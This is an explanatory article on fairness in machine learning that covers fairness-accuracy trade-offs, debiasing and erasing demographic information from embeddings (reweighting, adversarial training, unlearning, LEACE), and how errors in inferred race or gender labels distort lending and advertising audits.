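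Correcting errors can make predictions more accurate but less fair if most of the corrections go to one group. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals usually correct real errors, but mostly ones that hurt wealthier owners. A shop that lets customers correct their predicted gender could have the same problem if one group is much more likely to do so.

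### What experiments find

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that equalising recall across groups caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings. The models chose people for mental health outreach, apartment buildings for safety inspections, students for help staying in school and classroom projects for fundraising advice. Each programme could select only a fixed number, such as 500 people, so precision among those selected was the natural measure of accuracy.

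Before any correction, recall was at least 50% higher for the favoured group in a typical model, and the disparity reached 250% in the student data. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group, without changing the length of the list, and tested the thresholds on later data. Recall became much more equal, and precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting.

This result is relevant to a shop that picks a fixed number of likely parents for an offer and knows their age groups. It doesn't cover a shop that has to label every customer or doesn't know their age groups. Equalizing error rates probably also reduces accuracy less when the list is short, since the model can often replace someone just above the cut-off with someone from another group who is almost as likely to need help.

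Losses were larger in other experiments. On four standard datasets, *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that accuracy generally fell as fairness rose, and that the size of the drop depended on how far the original model was from the fairness target. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) describes accuracy as stable under fairness constraints because it changed by at most 6 points on five datasets. A 6-point loss would be nearly twice the loss in the gender example, so calling a trade-off "negligible" is partly a matter of judgment.

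*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied group-specific thresholds to models in eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and education. On data about law students, the thresholds reduced the gap in positive predictions by 96% to 97% for three models, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points for one model, 14.8 for another and only 1.0 for the third.

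These losses probably overstate how much accuracy the fairness constraint takes away. The corrected models used thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, while the original models used ordinary ones, and Narla didn't test thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint. In the gender example, the switch to maximising balanced accuracy alone accounts for the whole 3.2-point loss.

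Narla also found that one lending model scored well on fairness after correction but treated borrowers much worse. Before the correction, it predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, almost perfect parity. But the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% actually defaulted. The switch to balanced accuracy may explain part of this increase, but the ratio would not have shown it whatever the cause.

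Some corrections widened the gap. Of four models that started with a gap below 5 points, three ended with a larger one. In a random forest that predicted students' results, the gap between the sexes grew from 23.5 points to 36.3 because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that trained the model. Choosing them on separate records reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Developers should therefore test a corrected model on new people before concluding that fairness greatly reduces accuracy or that the method doesn't work.

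Few experiments measure the trade-off when the groups are also what the model predicts. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) comes close. It found that a gender classifier trained on a more balanced set of faces had more consistent recall across racial groups but slightly lower overall accuracy. In *Fairly Accurate*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025) studied a task where the label is also the group, predicting which of seven racial groups a social media post was about.

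They aimed for equal accuracy and rejected equalised odds, arguing that a model can satisfy both only if base rates are equal or its predictions are random. That claim is too strong, because a model with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate in every group is also 80% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates. Equal accuracy is still a reasonable goal when false positives and false negatives are equally bad.

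Without a fairness penalty, balanced accuracy ranged from 65.0% for posts about Native Americans to 86.9% for posts about Black people. Gupta and colleagues then added a training penalty for differences between the groups' errors. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 21.9 points to 5.5, and average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 82.0%. They suspect that the penalty helped training reach a better solution than it had without the penalty.

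Accuracy rose by 14 points on posts about Native Americans but fell by 3.0 points on posts about Black people and by 1.5 on posts about Middle Eastern people. The experiment can't show whether these losses were necessary for the other groups' gains or lowered accuracy for some groups without helping the others. A further experiment could require the same minimum accuracy for every group and check whether accuracy still falls for these two groups, which were the best served.

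## Rebalancing data and removing demographic information from embeddings

Separate thresholds change how a shop uses its scores. A shop can also intervene earlier, by changing its model's training data or removing a trait from the embeddings. These changes can serve two aims, which people often confuse. One is to hide a trait, so that nobody who obtains Ana's vector can tell her age from it. The other is to equalise errors, so that a model recognises older women as reliably as younger ones.

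Removing demographic information from embeddings doesn't guarantee equal error rates, or vice versa. If a shop removed all information about age from its embeddings, any gender predictor built on them would label the same share of younger and older customers as women. The shop's earlier model already labelled 42% of each group as women, yet it correctly identified 90% of younger women and only 70% of older women. A model can also have equal error rates even if a probe can predict everyone's age from its embeddings, because the model may not use that information.

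The target trait also limits what a developer can remove. A gender predictor can work without age information, but erasing gender would remove the information it needs. Erasing gender therefore can't fix a model that recognises fewer women than men. It does make sense if the shop wants to share its vectors with a company that doesn't need to know users' gender.

### Resampling and reweighting

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Resampling does much the same by repeating examples from a scarce group or dropping examples from a common one. A standard rule gives each person with audit attribute $a$ and target trait $t$ the weight

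$$w(a,t) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(T=t)}{P(A=a,\,T=t)}$$

Suppose the shop trains on 400 younger women, 600 younger men, 500 older women and 500 older men. Women are 45% of the total, so each age group would contain 450 women if age and gender were unrelated. Each younger woman gets a weight of 450/400 = 1.125, and each older woman a weight of 450/500 = 0.9. Once the men are weighted the same way, women make up 45% of both age groups, and the model is less likely to treat signs of age as signs of gender.

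But this rule gives less weight to older women, whom the shop's model already misses most often. A developer who wants equal recall would give them more. If the vectors reveal age, doubling the weight of older women turns an older customer's probability $p$ of being a woman into $2p/(1+p)$, so a probability of one third becomes one half. This has the same effect as lowering the cut-off for older customers from 0.5 to one third, so it mislabels just as many men. If the vectors don't reveal age, the extra weight changes the predictions for younger customers too.

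Rebalancing can work well when a misleading link in the data causes the gap, as may have been the case in Wang and Singh's study of gun owners. It's much less promising when the data contain too little information about a group. Weighting the data from 50 older women 10 times as heavily gives them as much influence on the model as 500 would have, but the model still learns from the habits of only 50 people.

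### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training removes a trait while the model is still learning its embeddings. A second model, the adversary, tries to predict the trait from each user's vector, and the main model learns vectors that do their job but defeat the adversary. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, write the objective for a recommender as

$$\min_{\Theta}\max_{\omega}\; L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda \sum_u L_{\text{adv}}(e_u, a_u)$$

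Here $e_u$ is user $u$'s vector and $a_u$ is their trait. $L_{\text{rec}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$ measure the errors of the recommender and the adversary. The adversary adjusts its parameters $\omega$ to reduce its error. The recommender adjusts its parameters $\Theta$, which include the vectors, to reduce its own error and increase the adversary's. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on hiding the trait.

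Resheff and colleagues brought this method to recommenders in 2018. At each step, they changed a user's vector $p_u$ as follows:

$$p_u \leftarrow p_u - \alpha\left[\frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial p_u} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial p_u}\right]$$

Suppose the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and for one number in Ana's vector the recommender's gradient is −2 and the adversary's is −3. Raising the number would help both models. Without the adversary, the number would rise by 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it rises by only 0.05, and with $\lambda = 1$ it falls by 0.1, which makes both the recommendations and the adversary's guess slightly worse.

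On MovieLens with $\lambda = 1$, the treatment seemed to work for vectors of 10 numbers but not for vectors of 50. Resheff and colleagues trained eight classifiers on the treated 10-number vectors, and the best identified gender 71.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for always guessing "man". With 50 numbers, accuracy was 86%, above the 77.8% for untreated vectors.

The objective may explain this result. It rewards the recommender for increasing the adversary's error, when the adversary's predictions should instead be close to random guesses. If the vectors lead the adversary to classify nearly every woman as a man and nearly every man as a woman, its error is high, but a new classifier can recover gender by learning the reverse rule. An auditor therefore has to train new classifiers on the finished vectors, as Resheff and colleagues did.

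Elazar and Goldberg reported a related failure in text earlier in 2018. According to Resheff and colleagues, the adversary could no longer identify the writers' demographic traits by the end of training, but other classifiers could still recover them from the same vectors. An adversary's failure is therefore not enough to show that demographic information has been removed.

Later work extended the method to other recommenders and to graphs. Ganhör and colleagues (2022) applied it to the recommender MultVAE. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, reran their method on two other kinds of recommender, with mixed results. On the larger of two MovieLens datasets, it reduced a neural attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 75.7% to 53.0% for one recommender, but only from 72.3% to 68.9% for the other. On the smaller dataset, the attacker's accuracy for the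 first recommender rose from 66.1% to 70.9%.

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang proposed for graph neural networks, adds a model that estimates the demographic group of users who haven't stated it, so that the adversary can train on all users.

Adversarial training is hard to keep stable. According to *FedAU2*, training too strongly against the trait destroys information that the recommender needs, while training too weakly leaves the trait in the embeddings. An adversary that hasn't learned anything yet also provides useless gradients. The paper's solution is to apply the reversed gradient only to users whose trait the adversary currently predicts correctly. The method was designed for services that keep each user's data on their own phone, where the updates sent to the server may also reveal the label that training should hide.

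### Unlearning after training

Attribute unlearning changes the vectors of a trained recommender. It differs from deleting some of a user's records, since the remaining records would still reveal gender.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LEGO*, developed a version for several traits at once. For each trait, their method makes a copy of the user vectors and adjusts it to reduce an estimate of the information it shares with that trait. A limit on how far the vectors can move protects the recommendations. The method then takes a weighted average of the copies:

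$$U^* = \alpha_1 U_1^* + \cdots + \alpha_k U_k^*, \qquad \alpha_i > 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

It chooses the weights to reduce the information about all the traits together. This is necessary because the copy without gender may still reveal age, and vice versa. If users later ask the service to hide their occupation too, it can make one more copy and choose new weights without starting again.

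Across three datasets and three recommenders, LEGO reduced attackers' balanced accuracy by an average of 24% and a standard measure of ranking quality by 3%. On the larger MovieLens dataset with a graph recommender, balanced accuracy for gender fell from 71.3% to 51.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. LEGO wasn't always the best method. When hiding both gender and age on a different recommender, it lowered attackers' average balanced accuracy from 71.9% to 56.3%, while an adversarial method reached 46.7%. These tests measure whether attackers can infer the traits, but not whether a model built on the vectors makes equal errors across demographic groups.

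The same method can appear to succeed completely or fail, depending on the attacker used to test it. Li and colleagues tested a method that makes individual users harder to tell apart by gender. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, a neural attacker's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.4%, but the accuracy of XGBoost, an attacker that combines many small decision trees, rose from 65.0% to 98.7%. XGBoost was more accurate after the treatment in all six combinations of dataset and recommender.

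The paper doesn't explain this. The method may shift each vector in a way that depends on the user's gender, leaving a pattern that decision trees can easily detect. Whatever the cause, a shop that tested its vectors only against the neural attacker would have released vectors that reveal gender almost perfectly.

Very low accuracy can also mislead, because an attacker can reverse the answers of a classifier that does worse than guessing. The best result for privacy is therefore accuracy equal to guessing. Another method in the same paper, which matches the overall distributions of women's and men's vectors, reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 37.7% on that dataset. The published figures imply that the test set had equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right half the time, while an attacker who reversed every XGBoost answer could be right 62.3% of the time.

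### Erasing a direction with LEACE

Concept erasure alters finished embeddings so that a given class of predictors can no longer read a chosen trait from them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this for linear predictors with a single formula. Belrose and colleagues published it in 2023, and He and colleagues write it as

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Here $x$ is a user's vector, $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The formula subtracts the average and rescales the result with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. For a trait with two groups, the groups' averages then differ along a single direction, and $P$ extracts the part of the rescaled vector along it. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns this part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from $x$.

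Suppose Ana's vector has two numbers that need no rescaling, and subtracting the average customer's vector from hers gives (1, 2). If the direction from the average younger customer to the average older customer is (0.6, 0.8), the part of her vector along it has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component in the age direction. The shop needs some customers' ages to compute the direction, but it can then apply the formula to customers whose ages it doesn't know.

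After this step, both age groups have the same average vector, and a short argument shows why that defeats linear predictors. Because a linear predictor's score $s$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, its average $\bar{s}$ must be the same in both groups. Let $\ell$ be the penalty for giving score $s$ to a person in group $a$. If the penalty is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, then

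$$E[\ell(s,a) \mid A=a] \;\ge\; \ell(\bar{s},a)$$

Assigning everyone the score $\bar{s}$ would therefore do at least as well as the predictor. Logistic regression uses a convex penalty, so on the data used to compute the formula, it can do no better than assigning everyone the same probability.

Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear predictor can use a difference in spread between the groups, and a cut-off on a linear score can sometimes do better than guessing. Suppose every younger customer scores 0, while 90% of older customers score 1 and 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off of 0.5 classifies 95% of customers correctly if the groups are the same size. Logistic regression wouldn't produce this rule, because its penalty for the few extreme scores would be too high.

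Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a similar problem in word embeddings. After developers removed the gender direction, words with the same gender associations still lay close together, so a classifier could recover those associations from the embeddings.

### Erasing age within each gender

The shop's gender predictor shows where the conflict that He and colleagues proved between linear erasure and the task comes from. Suppose a linear score reveals nothing about age among women or among men, at least on average. Women then have the same average score $w$ in both age groups, and men have the same average score $m$. If a share $q_a$ of age group $a$ are women, the group's average score is $m + q_a(w-m)$. The difference between older and younger customers is therefore

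$$(q_{\text{older}} - q_{\text{younger}})(w - m)$$

Erasing age overall requires this difference to be zero. Women are 50% of the older customers and 40% of the younger ones, so the first factor isn't zero. The second factor must therefore be zero, which means the score no longer distinguishes women from men on average. A developer who wants to keep a linear gender signal has to choose between erasing age overall and erasing it within each gender.

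Erasing age overall can create an error gap where none existed. Suppose a gender predictor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 2 for women and 0 for men in both age groups. If it labels customers who score above 1 as women, recall is 84% for both younger and older women. The average score is 0.8 for younger customers and 1.0 for older ones, only because more of the older customers are women. Erasure could remove this difference by raising every younger customer's score by 0.1 and lowering every older customer's by 0.1. This makes age harder to predict, but it also makes the gender predictor less fair, because recall rises to 86% for younger women and falls to 82% for older women.

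An alternative from He and colleagues, task-conditional LEACE, removes the age differences within each gender. It uses the same formula, but $P$ picks out up to two directions, one in which older and younger women differ and one in which older and younger men differ. The shop must know some customers' age and gender to compute these directions, but it can apply the result to customers whose age and gender it doesn't know. A linear model can then predict age from the embeddings only through age's link with gender.

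This brings the errors closer to equal, because younger and older women now have the same average score, but it doesn't guarantee equal recall. If both groups average 1 point above the cut-off, but the standard deviation is 1 for the younger women and 2 for the older ones, recall is 84% and 69% respectively.

The evidence for the method comes from images, not user embeddings. He and colleagues took 85 pairs of labels on celebrity face photos, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one label as the task and the other as the trait to hide. They tested vectors from four image models. After ordinary LEACE, linear attackers reached an AUC of at most 0.554 on new photos, but neural attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90. When the researchers gave attackers the task label and compared only photos that shared it, the AUC was again 0.86 to 0.90. LEACE removed less than 10% of this within-class leakage.

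The task-conditional version leaked slightly less within classes than ordinary LEACE, by 0.004 to 0.009. It helped with the task only for strongly associated pairs. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it prevented about two thirds of the accuracy loss for linear classifiers on comparisons between people with and without the trait. In the weakest third, it was very slightly worse than ordinary LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant in the planned test after correction for the number of tests.

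The benefit was much larger in their study of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

| AUC | Untreated | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
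| Collapsed lung, neural classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE badly damaged the linear classifier and hid chest tubes no better than the task-conditional version did. The LEACE vectors still leaked information about chest tubes beyond what the diagnosis gives, but only comparisons within each diagnosis showed this. A common audit would have missed it, because attackers who had only the vectors reached an AUC of 0.804 for chest tubes, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

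The theorem holds for any vectors, including Ana's, but these sizes may be different for hers. Age and gender are usually much less closely linked than chest tubes and collapsed lungs, so a shop would probably gain less from the task-conditional version.

### Cleaning one vector and leaving another

A model can produce several vectors for the same person, and a method may remove demographic information from only one of them. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, studied this with a language model that summarises hospital notes. They used adversarial training to make patients' recorded race harder to predict from the vector for the last token of the prompt. They then tested it on 2,500 patient records, with equal numbers from five groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

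A linear probe was right 20.3% of the time on the treated vector, but still about 32% of the time on the average of all the prompt's token vectors. A hospital that stored the average for its search system would have gained almost nothing from the treatment. Even when the researchers targeted the average vector in training, the lowest validation accuracy they reached was 30.8%.

The success on the last-token vector was also modest, partly because there was little to remove: the probe's accuracy was only 23.0% without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered it to 20.3%, but it rose to 22.7% when the researchers trained the model for longer. Race was easier to predict from the summaries than from the cleaned vector. A classifier that read them identified race 29.9% of the time, about the same as for summaries written by clinicians. Although these are hospital notes rather than customer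 logs, a shop should likewise test the exact vector it stores or shares, and anything else it releases alongside it.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Bias Analysis in Graph-Based Personalization Systems* (Ahire, Correia and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain graph network with FairGNN and with FairVGNN, which learns to mask features correlated with the audit attribute. One task was to predict whether users of the social network Pokec were over 25, and the researchers compared the results by gender. They found that FairGNN and FairVGNN can reduce gaps in predictions while users' vectors still cluster by group.

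The clusters matter if a platform uses the vectors for another purpose. Ahire and colleagues simulated a "people you may know" feature that suggests the users with the most similar vectors. If women's vectors cluster together, such a feature will mostly suggest women to women, even if the age predictions treat both genders equally.

### When group labels are missing

All of these methods require group labels for at least some users. A shop that has never asked for anyone's age can't compute weights by age, train an adversary to predict it, or find the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to it, though it can try to infer users' age groups first.

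In *fairGNN-WOD* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a two-stage method for graphs without group labels. The first stage looks for a hidden variable that explains users' features and connections, and uses it to split the users into two groups. A penalty keeps this variable from depending on the outcome the network will predict, since otherwise the method might, for example, infer an applicant's race from whether a bank approved their loan. The second stage divides each user's vector into several parts, finds the parts that predict the inferred group, and masks the group information in them. It also penalises covariance between the inferred group and the predictions.

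The researchers hid all group labels during training, then used the true labels to measure the gaps. They defined the groups by age in a dataset of credit card holders and by region in two samples from Pokec. One of the methods they compared was KSMOTE, which treats clusters of similar people as stand-ins for the missing groups and rebalances the classes within them. The gaps below are in percentage points.

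| Data | Method | Accuracy or AUC | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Plain graph network | 78.1% | 11.7 | 9.6 |
| Credit | KSMOTE | 73.6% | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Credit | fairGNN-WOD | 75.4% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Pokec-z | Plain graph network | 0.699 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Pokec-z | KSMOTE | 0.697 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Pokec-z | fairGNN-WOD | 0.703 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Pokec-n | Plain graph network | 0.689 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
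| Pokec-n | KSMOTE | 0.669 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Pokec-n | fairGNN-WOD | 0.691 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

fairGNN-WOD more than halved every gap. The paper says that it also consistently beat the other methods at prediction, but its accuracy on the credit data was 2.7 points below the plain network's. On Pokec, the differences in AUC are far smaller than the variation between runs.

It's less clear why the inferred groups should match the real ones. Without labels, a split that explains users' features and friendships well could reflect age, wealth or a shared hobby instead of region. Wang, Liu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that relies on homophily, but it applies to theirs too. The gaps between regions did shrink on Pokec, where region strongly shapes who is friends with whom. A shop whose customers' behaviour is less closely linked to age couldn't count on the same result and would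 need some customers' true ages to check.

A few known labels can therefore be very valuable. In *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use them to separate group-related features from the rest, then infer the missing labels from the group-related features. They also warn that a model that both infers groups and reduces the gaps between them can appear fairer than it is.

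Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 40 of 100 younger customers and 20 of 100 older ones. If it then reclassifies 10 younger customers with positive predictions as older, and 10 older customers with negative predictions as younger, each group has 30 positive predictions out of 100. The measured gap falls from 20 points to zero, although no customer's prediction has changed. One method prevents this by stopping the fairness objective from influencing how the model infers groups. fairGNN-WOD provides similar protection by freezing its first stage before the second starts.

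## What happens when predicted demographics are used for audits and advertising

Missing group labels are as much of a problem for auditors as for developers, because neither can compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to which. This is especially awkward for American credit card and car loan companies, which have to show that they don't discriminate by race but can't require applicants to state it. The usual solution, described in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018), is to predict each applicant's race.

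A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is twice as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rather than White are then 0.4 × 2 to 0.6 × 1, which is a 57% chance of being Black. The American consumer finance regulator used this method, called BISG, in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car loan company.

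*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) reports that LinkedIn infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names, while Airbnb has people guess users' race from names and photos. These methods don't need user embeddings, but groups predicted from embeddings will also contain errors, and those errors distort an audit in the same ways.

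### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Random mistakes in group labels make the groups look more alike. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another of equal size, and an auditor mislabels a random 20% of each group as the other, the measured gap falls from 20 points to 12.

The same mistakes distort the audit more when one group is small. If the second group is only 10% of applicants, the auditor correctly places 8 of every 100 applicants in it but also wrongly adds 18 from the larger group. Most of the people counted in the smaller group then belong to the larger one, and the measured gap is less than 6 points.

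An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for random errors, but real errors are rarely random. BISG is most likely to mislabel people who live among members of another group, and where people live is also related to their income and their chance of getting a loan.

Chen and colleagues use an invented lender to show how predicted demographics can distort an audit. The lender has 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and 100 from a poor neighbourhood, where the numbers are reversed. It approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who assigns all applicants to their neighbourhood's majority group would instead report approval rates of 100% for group A and 0% for group B.

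The second lender favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group B and 20% of group A in the poor one. Group A's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher because a larger share of its members live in the rich neighbourhood.

Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities as weights instead of turning them into labels. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. This gives the right answer for the first lender but not for the second.

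| | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Second lender | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both cases, since exactly 70% of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood belong to group A. The second result is wrong because an applicant's group is still related to the lender's decision within each neighbourhood. Let $Y$ be 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 otherwise, $A$ the applicant's true group and $Z$ the proxy, here the neighbourhood. With enough data, the error in the estimated approval rate for group $u$ is

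$$\hat{\mu}(u) - \mu(u) = -\frac{E\left[\text{Cov}\left(\mathbf{1}(A=u),\, Y \mid Z\right)\right]}{P(A=u)}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(A=u)$ is 1 for members of group $u$ and 0 for everyone else. For the second lender, the covariance for group A is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.021 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by group A's share of applicants, 0.5, and changing the sign gives an error of 0.042, or 4.2 points. The estimate is 4.2 points too high for group A and 4.2 points too low for group B, so the estimated gap is 8.4 points too large.

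The covariance is zero if the proxy contains everything that determined the decision. This could help an auditor of Ana's shop. If the shop uses only the embedding to decide who gets an offer, and the auditor predicts age group from the same embedding, customers with identical vectors get identical decisions, whatever their age. But the predicted age-group probabilities would have to be right for every kind of vector, which is much harder than being right on average.

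Chen and colleagues also tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They predicted race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small area used for population counts. The estimated gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants were too large with labels and too small with probabilities.

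The predicted labels exaggerated the gap in approval rates because the method labeled applicants as Black only if they lived in mostly Black tracts, where lenders approved Black applicants less often than elsewhere. Requiring more confidence before assigning a label made the exaggeration worse. At a cut-off of 0.9, the method left 63% of applicants without a label, and those it labeled as Black came from the most segregated areas.

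On the mortgage data, the true gap lay between the two estimates, but an auditor can't rely on this, because both estimates are too high for the second invented lender. The auditor needs evidence about how decisions differ between groups within an area, which the proxy alone can't provide.

### Audits of advertising

Outside auditors of an advertising platform have even less information, because the platform reports only totals. Their best available method is to target two advertisements at the same people at the same time and compare who sees them. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both advertisements, so they can't easily explain a gap such as a job advertisement reaching a smaller share of Black users than a neutral one.

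Researchers who audit advertising usually draw their audiences from public voter lists, but only a few American states record race on theirs. Imana and colleagues examined the use of BISG, which infers race from surname and location, for audits in other states. In a sample of North Carolina voters, about half of the people BISG labelled as Black were not Black, and 14% of those it labelled as White were Black.

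Suppose an auditor targets 5,000 people labelled Black and 5,000 labelled White. The platform shows a neutral advertisement to 10% of both Black and White users, but a job advertisement to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of White users. With correct labels, Black users would make up 50% of those who see the neutral advertisement and 43.5% of those who see the job advertisement. This 6.5-point difference would be statistically significant. If the labels had North Carolina's error rates, the measured difference would be about 2 points, which the auditor couldn't distinguish from chance.

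Imana and colleagues simulated many such audits. With an audience of 10,000 and a delivery rate of 6.5%, an auditor who ignored the label errors would have missed cases where Black users saw the job advertisement about 15% to 41% less often than White users. Larger audiences and a stricter BISG cut-off each narrowed this range.

They also propose a correction. The auditor measures BISG's error rates on people whose race is known, uses them to estimate how many Black and White users saw each advertisement, and runs the statistical test on these estimates. In the simulations this revealed the hidden differences. However, the correction also magnifies differences that arise by chance. In the example above it would more than double the measured difference, but the test treats the corrected numbers as direct counts, so a fair platform could fail too often. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that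 they haven't modelled the uncertainty in the error rates, and they haven't yet tried the method on real advertisements.

Imana and colleagues prove that label errors always make the difference look smaller, assuming that a platform's treatment of people depends on their true race and is otherwise unrelated to whether BISG predicts it correctly. The mortgage results seem to contradict this, but they rest on different assumptions. If a platform instead shows fewer job advertisements in mostly Black neighbourhoods, the errors are no longer independent of delivery, and the audit could exaggerate the difference.

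### Corrections that use predicted groups

A company may also use predicted groups to make its system fairer, and prediction errors then affect people directly. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* tested this with a method from LinkedIn that reorders a list so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the whole population. The researchers applied it to rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 horse riders, and compared the results from the best available labels with those from labels predicted from names or faces.

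With predicted labels, the chess ranking was much less fair than it could have been, and one pair of name-based tools made it less fair than the original. That pair labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White men. As a result, most of the "Hispanic men" the method promoted were White, and actual Hispanic men had less representation near the top than before. Results for the riders were closer to the ideal overall, although some groups were still worse off. Crowdworkers guessed the "best available" race labels from photos, so only the gender labels came from the people in the rankings.

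Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about classification. They tested six bias corrections on each of three datasets. On one dataset, a model used tweets to predict whether 736 American politicians were Democrats or Republicans. Wang and Singh measured fairness as the lower of the two genders' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. Without correction, the ratio was 0.52. Three existing models predicted gender correctly for 83% to 88% of the men but only 57% to 68% of the women.

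| Correction | Ratio with true gender | Ratio with predicted gender |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.90 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Reweighting | 0.91 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Making feature distributions match | 0.84 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Training with a fairness constraint | 0.89 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.94 | 0.70–0.71 |

Every correction helped even with predicted gender, though much less than with true gender, and the model's accuracy barely changed. Separate thresholds lost the most effectiveness with predicted gender because the label determines which threshold applies to each person. Matching the feature distributions was the least sensitive to label errors across the study's three datasets, but on this one it was also the least effective with true labels. The differences between methods in the last column are too small to show which is best, since the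 test set had only about 150 politicians.

Wang and Singh also flipped labels at random in data on criminal defendants and on credit card customers. When 70% to 80% of the labels were right, all six methods performed similarly. However, their ratio measures statistical parity, not whether the models made the same number of mistakes about each group. If male and female politicians differ in party, even a perfect model would score below 1.

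Group size probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Wang and Singh always compared two large groups, while the rankings in the other study included combinations of race and gender with very few members. A few mislabelled White men can easily outnumber the real members of such a group. Predicted labels are therefore riskiest for a shop that wants to correct its treatment of a small minority.

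### Whom name-based tools get wrong

Auditors can't assume that a tool works equally well for everyone. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared the guesses of four tools that infer gender from names and four that infer race with how 19,924 academic authors described themselves. The tools' errors were spread very unevenly across demographic groups.

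Some of this unevenness comes from the data the tools use. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* describes a list of American first names drawn from mortgage applications. Compared with the census, these applications overrepresent White and Asian people and underrepresent Black and Hispanic people, so a tool that uses the list without adjustment will tend to miss people in the underrepresented groups. BISG also performs poorly for people who change their surname after marrying someone of another race.

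*Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that strict confidence cut-offs reduced mistakes among the names that the tools classified, but left so many names unclassified that the overall error rate rose. The excluded people disproportionately came from Asian countries. An advertising auditor who raises the BISG cut-off faces a similar problem, because the remaining audience contains only people whose names and addresses are typical of their race.

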